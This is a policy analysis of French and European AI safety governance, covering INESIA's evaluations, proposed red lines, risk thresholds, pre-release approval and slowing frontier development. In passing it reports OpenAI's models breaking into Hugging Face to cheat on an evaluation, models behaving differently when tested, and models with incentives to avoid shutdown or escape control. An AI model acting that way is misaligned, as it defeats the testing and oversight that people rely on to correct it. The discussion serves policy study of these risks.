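INESIA's work on weapons comes under a heading that covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons and explosives, but according to ANSSI, it measures the sensitive knowledge that models share in biology and chemistry. In a test of this kind, experts grade a model's answers to dangerous questions. This is cheaper and quicker than a study like RAND's, which compared teams with and without a model's help. But a model that recites a procedure correctly may still be useless to a beginner whose experiment has failed, and one that scores modestly on written questions may be good at working out from a description what went wrong. Good results on a knowledge test are a reason to run the more expensive kind of study.

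In its work on information manipulation, the institute measures which of the competing narratives in public debate AI models favour in their answers. A researcher might ask twenty chatbots who started a war and count how many repeat the version a foreign government promotes. The findings help the state detect foreign propaganda campaigns, especially those that use AI. This work is narrower than "harmful manipulation" in the Code of Practice, which mainly concerns models that are good at changing people's minds. A chatbot could give neutral answers about the war and still be very persuasive when a propagandist instructs it to be.

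The fourth area is AI agents. ANSSI's description of this work repeats its line on cyberattacks word for word, apparently by mistake, but adds that the results inform the agency's advice on deploying agents safely.

The list covers three of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine, but omits loss of control. The work on agents may cover part of that risk, since a model that can break out of a test has one of the abilities it would need to escape human control. But having the ability doesn't mean a model would try to escape. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, without any instruction to attack the company. A test that orders a model to attack a tunnel wouldn't show whether it tends to do such things without being told to.

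In 2027 the institute plans to follow up on the diagnosis of incidents, which might lead it to do more work on this subject. It also wants better evaluation methods, closer links with other French evaluators, and more technical work with foreign institutes. It wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, the techniques for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so that France does not depend on foreign companies for them.

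### What INESIA can and cannot demand

No company has to give INESIA access to its models. The institute can download open-weight models, which its engineers can then modify freely, including by training them not to refuse requests in order to find out what information they contain. For a closed model such as ChatGPT, it either tests the public version as any customer could or asks the developer for better access.

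Testing only the public version of a model can understate what the model can do. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 sensitive chemistry questions, but the public version refuses 50 of those 60. An outside tester would record a score of 10%. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, the same model would answer all 60. The Code therefore calls for evaluators to test a version with few safeguards, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. Outside testers also have trouble running cyber tests, because companies tend to block accounts that appear to be hacking.

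The UK AI Security Institute is in much the same legal position. It belongs to a ministry, has no legal personality, and began without any power to demand models or delay their release. In practice it gets far more access to models. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and it tested both jointly with its American counterpart.

| | INESIA | UK AI Security Institute | AI Office |
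|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Partnership of four public bodies | Part of a British ministry | Part of the European Commission |
| Staff | Drawn from the members | Its own | Its own |
| Access to closed models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees, as several have | Can demand it under the AI Act |
| Power over release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

Companies seem to cooperate with the British institute because it is well funded, has recruited people from the leading laboratories, and may find a weakness in their models before criminals do. The American government has obtained similar access by agreement. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Under such agreements, however, a company can offer only a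 few days for testing, or stop cooperating once the results become inconvenient.

France can act quickly on INESIA's findings. If the institute discovered that a new model could reliably take over tunnel controls, ANSSI could warn operators the same day, but action against the model itself would have to come from the European Commission. ANSSI says that INESIA's work supports the application of the AI Act at European level, though the Act gives the institute no formal role. The AI Office could appoint outside experts from INESIA's members for an evaluation. A French market surveillance authority may also ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs this for its own work, but in either case the Commission decides whether to act.

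### The international network and its new name

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. According to LNE, the network had ten members when France joined. Members include Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. The European Commission is also a member, so the people who test models for France regularly meet the officials who can act on the results.

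The institutes compare methods by testing the same models together. In one exercise led by Singapore, nine members, including France, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Among other things, they checked whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Swahili or Telugu. Safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the AI models used to grade the answers. One institute could not easily have found this out alone, because few have staff who can judge a chatbot's replies in Telugu, Farsi and Korean.

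Joint testing also makes it harder for a company to dismiss an unfavorable result. If the French institute alone reports that a model helps with chemical weapons, the company can blame the French method. That excuse is much weaker if four institutes get the same result with their own testers.

In late 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two most important members had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers shifted its focus from bias to weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. France didn't need to rename its institute because it had chosen the word *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security.

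The technical work continued despite the turn against regulation that accompanied the American change of name, so governments may still care about the risks that brought the institutes together. But measurement may be the most that they can still agree on. The United States can take part in a study of how to test for biological risks without accepting any rule about what to do with the results. Because they cooperate only on measurement, the network's members have no shared view of when a model is too dangerous to release. If INESIA and its partners all found that a model had crossed an alarming threshold, each government would decide separately how to respond, and most have no law that would let them do much.

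### Should it become an agency?

Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) called for a French authority for AI a year before INESIA opened. The government chose a partnership instead. INESIA could be strengthened in several ways, which would solve different problems.

Legal personality is probably the least important thing INESIA lacks. The British institute, ANSSI and PEReN all operate without it. ANSSI and PEReN are *services à compétence nationale*, government services with a national remit and their own head and staff. The government could give INESIA the same status by decree, without a law. INESIA would then have a director whom companies such as OpenAI could contact, and staff whose main job was testing AI. At present, a serious wave of cyberattacks could pull ANSSI's specialists back to emergency work just when the state most needed to know what the latest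 models could do.

More money would help with recruitment and access. As a rough guess, 50 specialists at €120,000 each, including employer's contributions, would cost €6 million a year. Another €4 million a year might pay for computing power and the use of models. The €130 million for defensive AI would cover all of this for 13 years. But unless INESIA is exempted from civil service hiring rules, as the British institute is, it might have the budget and still lose candidates to Mistral.

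A formal role for INESIA under the AI Act is the most attractive idea and the hardest to achieve. France very probably could not make companies hand over models to a national institute, for the same reason it could not license them. It could offer the AI Office a standing agreement under which INESIA's members carry out evaluations on its behalf. INESIA would supply specialists, and the AI Office, which has few testers, would supply the legal powers that INESIA lacks. Other governments might object to French officials examining Mistral or its competitors, so the AI Office would be wise to give those cases to someone else.

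The state can choose which models its ministries and hospitals use, and this could help too. INESIA could test the models and insist on proper access, and some developers would agree to this to win the contracts. The Code gives companies another reason to cooperate, since signatories normally need qualified outside evaluators, who are scarce.

There are good arguments for the light structure. It let France start work at once with experienced people, while a new agency might have spent its first two years on recruitment and offices. ANSSI already has secure premises and staff cleared to handle secrets. A partnership can also bring in other bodies as needed. ANSSI (2025) describes an analysis of the cyber risks of AI that it led with INESIA's other three members, as well as the data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries signed it. On the day of INESIA's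 conference, CNIL, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN also released PANAME, a free tool that attacks a model to check whether it has memorised personal data. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) gives an example of the risk: ChatGPT once disclosed such data when asked to keep repeating the word "poem".

These examples show that the four bodies work well together, but they could have done both projects without INESIA, so it is unclear what the institute adds. Its distinctive task is to keep up with frontier AI by testing each important new model within days of its release, year after year. People on loan from other jobs will find that difficult. A government service with its own director and budget, still housed with ANSSI and drawing on the other members, would keep most of the current arrangement's advantages and cost very little by the standards of French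 AI spending.

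## Red lines, risk thresholds and testing before release

INESIA and its foreign partners can measure what a model is able to do, but no international rule sets out which results should keep a model off the market. Several groups want governments to decide this in advance. A red line forbids a use or behaviour of AI whatever its benefits. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk or capability above which a company may not develop or release a model without further safeguards. A government can also require approval before release, based on an independent examination of the product. These ideas depend on one another, since enforcing a red line requires a test for when somebody has crossed it, and examiners in an approval system need a threshold to judge products against.

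### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. CeSIA organised it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. The call, published in French as *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcing it.

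More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines by its launch, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Some people who build frontier AI also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. They signed as individuals and their companies did not join them, although the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company. Signing is a small commitment, though, because the call doesn't hold anyone to a particular limit.

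The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses none. It wants scientists and diplomats to choose and define the lines together. Some of the examples concern what people do with AI, and others concern what an AI system can do. Each leaves something important undecided.

| Example of a red line | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons | Does it cover an AI system that only recommends a launch? |
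| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | How long must a person have to decide? |
| No systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | How much help is too much, given what textbooks contain? |
| No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Does release to vetted security firms count? |
| No systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Does it cover every system with the ability, or only those that use it? |
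| No systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them | Does it forbid models that anyone can download? |

The last question shows why vagueness is a serious objection. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so a literal reading would ban every open-weight model, including several harmless ones from Mistral. A looser reading, requiring only that each user can switch off their own copy, would permit almost everything. Governments could therefore agree to the same wording while holding opposite views of what it bans.

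The campaign answers that definitions come out of negotiation, and the chemical weapons treaty shows how this can work. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those not yet invented, and lists particular substances that factories must declare and inspectors monitor. An AI agreement could similarly forbid serious help with weapons of mass destruction and attach a set of tests that experts revise. In a March 2026 report, the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty began listing ways people might misuse AI in its field.

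The EU has some red lines of its own. The AI Act bans social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation, and the AI Omnibus added a ban on systems that produce child abuse material, which is also one of the campaign's examples. These bans cover particular practices or products, but the Act does not set a capability level that a general-purpose model may never reach.

### How far governments have got

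The organisers planned for governments to endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and consult on a fuller list in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would welcome the list and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start talks on a treaty.

Delegations from more than 80 countries went to New Delhi, and their declaration described every measure in it as voluntary and non-binding. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the declaration. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the American government, said it totally rejected global governance of AI. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all called for some form of international oversight, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought a treaty that China would sign was possible.

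France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had promised to work towards a consensus on AI safety. The leaders' declarations dealt most fully with children online. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the discussions of AI more generally centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

President Macron tried again on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The American treasury secretary joined the discussion, but the United States did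 not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Both plans run past the Global Call's deadline. In early December, with less than four weeks left, governments had not agreed on a single list of red lines or opened negotiations on one.

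The campaign can point to some progress below that level. It held six workshops in five countries, and the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. It presents this as independent agreement, which is somewhat overstated because the campaign convened the workshops itself. CeSIA also analysed 1,534 submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI and found that 73% mentioned safety and that more favoured binding rules than voluntary ones, even among companies. People who write to the UN about AI governance are more likely than most to support it, but that explains the companies' answers less well.

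### Red lines without the great powers

If the United States and China stayed out of an agreement, most frontier developers would be free to ignore it. The organisers reply that the great powers negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little, and that smaller countries wrote the 1997 treaty banning landmines without the largest military powers.

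The precedents are less encouraging on a closer look. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a large weapons programme for years, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban seems to last when members can check on one another and none expects to lose a war by obeying it. The chemical weapons treaty meets the first condition, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. For AI, the organisers propose that an independent body verify compliance and that national governments license advanced systems and punish violations.

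Some red lines would need much less trust between countries than others. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which required neither side to give up anything it wanted. A ban on AI that improves itself would be far harder to agree on, because each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret and gaining a decisive lead. Negotiators might therefore be wise to start with the nuclear rule and a ban on AI helping anyone make biological weapons, which no government wants terrorists to have.

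CeSIA argues that other countries can move ahead despite an American refusal. That is true of rules on sales, because the EU can bar a model that crosses a red line from its market, wherever the developer is based. But the EU can't stop a laboratory in California or Shenzhen from building the model, and an agreement among Europeans would do little about a model that escapes or that criminals use from abroad.

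### One failure in a billion hours

CeSIA wants Europe to treat AI models more like aircraft. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), written just before enforcement of the AI Act's frontier rules began, describes the EU's 1,389-page safety standard for large aeroplanes. Among other things, the standard requires that any single failure able to destroy the aircraft have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight.

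There are about 8,766 hours in a year, so for an aircraft that never landed, the limit works out as follows:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours a year ≈ 114,000 years

This figure is for each kind of failure, not for the whole aircraft. The regulators who devised the limit began with a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the permitted risk among them:

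1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

If all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, an aircraft in continuous flight would suffer one of them about every 1,140 years. The limit also looks less extreme for a whole fleet. Ten thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year fly 30 million hours a year in total, and would experience any given failure about once in 33 years.

Engineers check this by measuring how often each component fails and calculating how likely several are to fail together, rather than by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. Suppose a flight computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours and has an equally reliable backup. If the two fail independently, the chance that both break down in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The calculation works because the parts are separate, their failure rates are known from long experience, and the laws of physics are the same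 in the test and in flight.

A frontier model differs from an aircraft in all these respects. Its billions of parameters do not have individual failure rates. A second copy of the model is a poor backup because it has the same weaknesses as the first. Attackers deliberately search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, whereas metal fatigue involves no adversary. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in normal use.

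Testing the whole model from the outside cannot establish a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion either. By a standard statistical rule, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. So 10,000 test conversations without a failure show, at that confidence level, only that fewer than about one in 3,300 will go wrong. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, that result is compatible with about 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

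CeSIA's comparison with aviation is stronger on who does the checking. European aviation regulators verify the manufacturer's evidence, and their own pilots take part in the test flights. The AI Act does not require outside tests of frontier models, and CeSIA notes that even a pressure cooker needs third-party certification. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how self-assessment can fail. The American regulator left much of the certification work to Boeing, which assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly if a new control system activated wrongly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. For AI, the case supports independent checks and shows that a very low calculated risk can be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong.

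CeSIA also uses aviation to answer the fear that rules stifle innovation, arguing that the industry grew because of its safety standards. Passengers' trust certainly helped, but airlines had been carrying people for decades before regulators adopted the one-in-a-billion limit, and many of the rules came from investigations of fatal crashes. Two companies now build most of the world's large airliners, in part because certifying a new one costs so much. That might worry a French minister who hopes that Mistral will catch up with OpenAI.

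CeSIA replies more directly that the frontier rules apply to only a handful of providers, and that the AI Act cannot have caused Europe's lag because it did not exist when ChatGPT appeared. The second reply is right about the past but doesn't show how much a stricter system would hold Europe back in future.

### Thresholds before the evidence is in

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants to set risk thresholds for AI, though it accepts that AI lacks the evidence that other industries have. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments recognised that they had a role in identifying levels of severe risk, and 16 companies promised to publish their own thresholds. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit of February 2025, proposes that governments take over this work. They would agree that the world needs standard thresholds,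 adopt interim ones, settle on common definitions of terms such as "control" and "deception", and each create a national regulator by the end of 2025.

The interim thresholds would be qualitative. A model would count as especially dangerous if it could help synthesise biological agents, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. CFG would combine these criteria with a ceiling on training compute. Experts would turn the criteria into measurements as the science improved, and the AI summits would revise the thresholds regularly. CFG notes that regulators in radiology and food safety also relied on expert consensus where they had little experimental data.

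The first version of a risk threshold for biological weapons might cover any model that gives a beginner "substantial help". Two years later, experts might replace this with a test of whether beginners who use the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory task as beginners who use a search engine. The first version is open to argument, but it would apply during those two years, and a company whose model obviously exceeded it could not claim that there was no standard.

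Thresholds of this kind measure capability instead of risk, which makes them usable now. Some simple arithmetic shows the difference:

expected successful attacks a year = attempts a year × chance that each succeeds

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a pathogen for an attack, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The world can expect one successful attack every 1,000 years on average. If a model makes each group ten times as likely to succeed, this becomes one every 100 years. Nobody knows how many groups try or their chance of success without the model, so nobody can calculate the risk. But an experiment can give a rough estimate of how much the model helps, and governments could decide, without knowing the other two numbers, that a tenfold increase is too much.

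Because of this shortcut, a capability threshold can be wrong in both directions. A model that crosses it may be quite safe if only a few vetted laboratories can use it, while a model just below it may be dangerous if hundreds of millions of people have access. This is a good reason for a threshold to trigger stronger safeguards rather than an automatic ban.

AI companies already have thresholds like these. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model with a critical level of cyberattack capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But companies can change the limits they set for themselves. In February 2026, as CeSIA's newsletter noted, Anthropic gave up its promise never to train or release a new model without sufficient safety measures, under pressure from its competitors. A limit that applied to every company would remove much of that pressure, which is probably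 the best argument for CFG's proposal. Governments can relax limits too, but they usually have to do so publicly and answer for the decision.

The Paris summit did not take up the proposal. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank, participants had to present companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Something like CFG's first request appeared 21 months later in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They have not yet said what level of risk would be too high.

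CFG also suggests that a country could accept another country's finding that a model is low-risk, so that developers need not repeat every test. Aviation regulators already do this, but European authorities relied largely on the American approval of the 737 MAX and insisted on their own review only after the crashes. Even with mutual recognition, each regulator needs enough staff to check the other's conclusions when something looks wrong.

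### Keeping the limits up to date

A limit written for the models of 2026 may be useless by 2028. Updating the rules quickly is one of the main concerns of Barichella (2026), in *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035*, a study for the Institut Jacques Delors, a pro-European think tank in Paris. The study, commissioned by an association of IT managers, draws on a dozen interviews and 460 survey responses. All but 37 of the responses came from the institute's own network, so they reflect the views of people close to European policy more than those of the public.

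Barichella argues that the AI Act is too slow to revise and relies too much on companies' self-assessments. He proposes that, by 2028, the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, should be able to revise the Act's risk categories every year without the full legislative procedure. He would also have outsiders carry out more of the assessments and extend the list of banned uses, particularly in facial recognition and other biometrics. Those bans would protect people from surveillance and have little to do with catastrophic risk. His call for "kill switches", which would let developers deactivate an autonomous system instantly, is more relevant to that risk. He also wants human supervision throughout a model's life.

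Annual revision would solve a real problem, but the EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and only to the Commission. A ban on a whole type of AI is hard to call non-essential. The proposal would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the Commission adjusted technical thresholds every year, as it can already do for training compute, and the Parliament and the Council decided on new bans.

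A kill switch is worth having as long as its limits are clear. It works only on computers the developer controls. It would not have undone the damage at Hugging Face, and it does not help once a model has copied itself elsewhere or its weights are public. Developers would also have to test it regularly, including on models that have an incentive to avoid shutdown because it would keep them from finishing their task.

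Barichella is more pessimistic about the great powers than the Global Call's organisers are. He considers a binding world framework unlikely in the short term, and recommends international technical standards and agreements between regions instead. He also wants the EU to require its main trading partners to adopt its standards for responsible AI. The EU did something similar with data protection, but it has less leverage over AI. Three American companies control 65% of the European cloud market, according to the study, so Washington could put pressure on Europe in return.

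### A French plan to evaluate chatbots before sale

On 10 November 2026, the day after the Paris Call, a commission of nine experts gave President Macron a report on generative AI and human vulnerability. The AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina led the commission, which held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

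The boldest recommendation is that no company should put a generative AI system for consumers on the market until experts from several disciplines have evaluated its risks, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), an automated summary of an article from the news site 01net, adds that the proposal is modelled on the approval of medicines, would also require a favourable evaluation for a system to stay on the market, and would exempt professional tools.

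This proposal concerns psychological and social harm. Benyamina, Gaillard and colleagues write about people who stop practising skills they delegate to a chatbot, emotional attachment to AI companions, AI toys, sexual deepfakes, bias and chatbots' influence on voters. The evaluation they want would not test models for dangerous knowledge of pathogens or a tendency to escape human control, so citing the report as French support for licensing frontier models overstates what it proposes.

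The evidence for these harms is uneven. *Protéger sans empêcher*, a summary by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the state advisory council that set up the commission, reports that 92% of teenagers say they spend more time on these tools than they would like. It also cites an MIT study in which writing with a chatbot reduced a measure of mental activity by 55%. The study recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, too few to show that millions of users are losing the ability to think for themselves. The report's figure of 33 million users in France is a better argument for caution, because even a rare harm would affect many people.

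Evaluation before release is not ideal for this kind of harm. Dependence on an AI companion may develop over many months, and a company can change the chatbot's personality overnight with an update. A short trial would catch a product that flatters suicidal users or talks to children about sex, but it would probably miss a slow decline in teenagers' ability to write. The commission's request to give authorities and approved researchers access to usage data looks more promising for detecting such a decline.

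France very probably could not introduce the rule alone, any more than it could license frontier models alone. The commission's proposal would need a majority in Brussels, where governments have just eased the Act's requirements.

### What approval would mean for catastrophic risk

If the EU applied the same principle to catastrophic risk, it would have to examine models instead of consumer products and drop the exemption for professional tools. A model sold only to security firms or biology laboratories may be far more dangerous than a companion chatbot, because its customers want the abilities that could do the most damage.

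Requiring approval before sale makes sense for emotional dependence, because a chatbot can't make anyone dependent before people use it. But a model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so a rule aimed at loss of control would also need a check before extensive internal use. The EU's legal powers are weakest at that stage.

Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, and mostly the same patients experience both. If someone used an AI model to engineer a pandemic, the victims might never have used the model themselves. It is much harder to say how many hours of saved office work would justify a small increase in that risk, so AI regulators would need a fixed limit like the one CFG proposes, rather than weighing benefits and harms case by case.

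The greatest change under an approval system would be that providers could not release a model until officials agreed. At present, they may release one unless officials find a problem and intervene. A shortage of staff, which now means that risky models may get through unexamined, would instead delay harmless ones.

In one respect, testing before release suits catastrophic risk better than psychological harm. Experts can find out in a few weeks whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, without waiting to see how the public uses it. Testing for catastrophic risk is also more valuable, because society can correct a chatbot that flatters its users but can't reverse a pandemic. The case for testing is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after publication.

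Companies would object most strongly to the loss of innovation. A European review of a new medicine can take up to 210 days, not counting the time the company needs to answer questions. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so if AI reviews took that long, Europeans would always be using outdated models. Hospitals and banks would also have to defend themselves without the newest tools against attackers elsewhere who had them. Officials might also be too cautious, since the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster but would rarely notice the absence of a useful one.

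Supporters could answer many of these objections with a narrower system. Only models clearly more capable than those already approved would need a full review, perhaps a dozen a year. The law could set a deadline of, say, 30 working days, since the Code of Practice describes 20 as enough for most evaluations. Vetted defenders could use the model during the review. This would still delay the most advanced models by about six weeks, and it would work only if the AI Office had enough specialists to meet the deadline.

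The weakness of the tests is harder to overcome. Since no test can prove a model safe, the approval would have to be limited to a more modest claim, such as that qualified testers with full access tried for 20 days and did not find that the model crossed the threshold. This is a weaker assurance than EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, can give about an aircraft, but a stronger one than anyone outside the company can give about many models on sale today.

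The EU could adopt an approval rule without the consent of the United States or China, but the rule would have much less effect on models that anyone can download from abroad. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, without any safety evaluation, according to CeSIA. The EU could prevent European firms from offering services based on such an unapproved model, but it could not stop criminals from downloading it.

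The American position may also be less fixed than it looks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that an industry-funded body supervised by the US government should test the most powerful models, and CeSIA reports that the Trump administration was studying a similar idea. If such a body were created, European regulators could use its test results for most of their evidence and have their few specialists focus on repeating the most important tests.

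## Slowing frontier development and monitoring it internationally

On 16 September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe should help AI companies "pace the frontier", which means developing the most capable models more slowly. Pacing affects how soon the next model exists, while testing before release is used to decide whether a particular model may go on sale. Nearly all the companies that decide how fast to develop these models are in the United States and China. Several governments want an international body to monitor frontier AI, but they had not created one by early December.

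### What von der Leyen proposed

Von der Leyen told the members, "I will invite the main frontier labs for a discussion" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The discussion would cover how to support the industry's own efforts to slow down. She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

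The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published four days earlier. He urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside them. He also wanted the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law so they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and said that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

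Von der Leyen relied heavily on the executives' warnings about "self-recursive models", by which she presumably meant AI that helps to build its successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Such warnings are a shaky basis for policy, because Zuckerberg had already shown that the executives did not agree, and those who wanted to slow down could change their minds when a competitor pulled ahead.

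The initiatives listed in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) include the meeting with the laboratories and further work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. None of them is a law on the pace of development, a limit on training or a new institution. In the same speech, von der Leyen announced a law that would make social media platforms prove they are safe for children, but she did not ask frontier developers for any such proof.

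*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collected reactions to the speech. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found von der Leyen unusually direct about the risks, but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation, and a plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider, head of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had loosened its digital rules. His complaint applies more to the postponed high-risk rules than to the frontier rules, which the AI Omnibus left unchanged.

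### Which law could slow development

Some members of the Parliament think the EU already has the law it needs. Shortly before the speech, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could escape human control. Michael McNamara, who steered the AI Omnibus through the Parliament, answered that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario" (LaCasse, *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, asked for full enforcement.

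Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can restrict a single dangerous model or take it off the EU market. But nothing in the Act limits how fast the industry as a whole develops AI. If ten companies each released an acceptable model every two months, none would break the law, even if hospitals and software maintainers could not keep up with what the models made possible.

Von der Leyen's proposal to support companies that want to slow down together raises a problem under competition law. The EU treaty bans agreements between companies that limit technical development, and this would cover an agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to improve their models more slowly. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The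 antitrust exemption that Amodei wants from Washington would not protect companies from EU competition law.

The treaty allows an exception for agreements that bring benefits customers share, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. The Commission can reassure companies in writing that it sees no problem with an agreement, as it did in April 2020 when makers of generic medicines needed to coordinate to prevent shortages in hospitals. It could send a similar letter about a shared limit on AI models that improve themselves, without asking the Parliament or the Council. The letter would have to exclude any deal on prices, and it should not let the leading companies agree on terms that keep Mistral from catching up. It would allow a slowdown but not require one, so Meta could carry on as before.

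A compulsory slowdown would need a new EU law, which would probably take years. A revised Code of Practice could include promises about the pace of development much sooner, but they would cover only companies willing to sign. National laws are the least likely route because the AI Act creates legal obstacles and von der Leyen, in the same speech, asked governments for a "pact against gold-plating", a promise not to add national requirements to EU legislation.

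### Slowing some uses and not others

Two months later, on 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and ethics group recommended a different approach in a joint statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism. Lower-risk applications would be free to move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse would first need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

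A tool that translates museum guides could thus be released to the public immediately, but an agent that runs part of the electricity grid would have to wait, because it acts without human approval and an error could cut off a city's power before an engineer noticed. Publishing a powerful model's weights is perhaps the clearest example of a step that is hard to reverse.

Unlike a general slowdown, delaying only the uses of AI that could do the most damage would not hold back products such as a hospital's scheduling software. It is also close to the AI Act's original idea of regulating uses, so the EU could build on work it has already done. Its weakness is that the same model can run both a museum guide and an agent on the power grid. If the danger comes from the model itself, for instance because it can break out of a test, delaying some of its uses comes too late.

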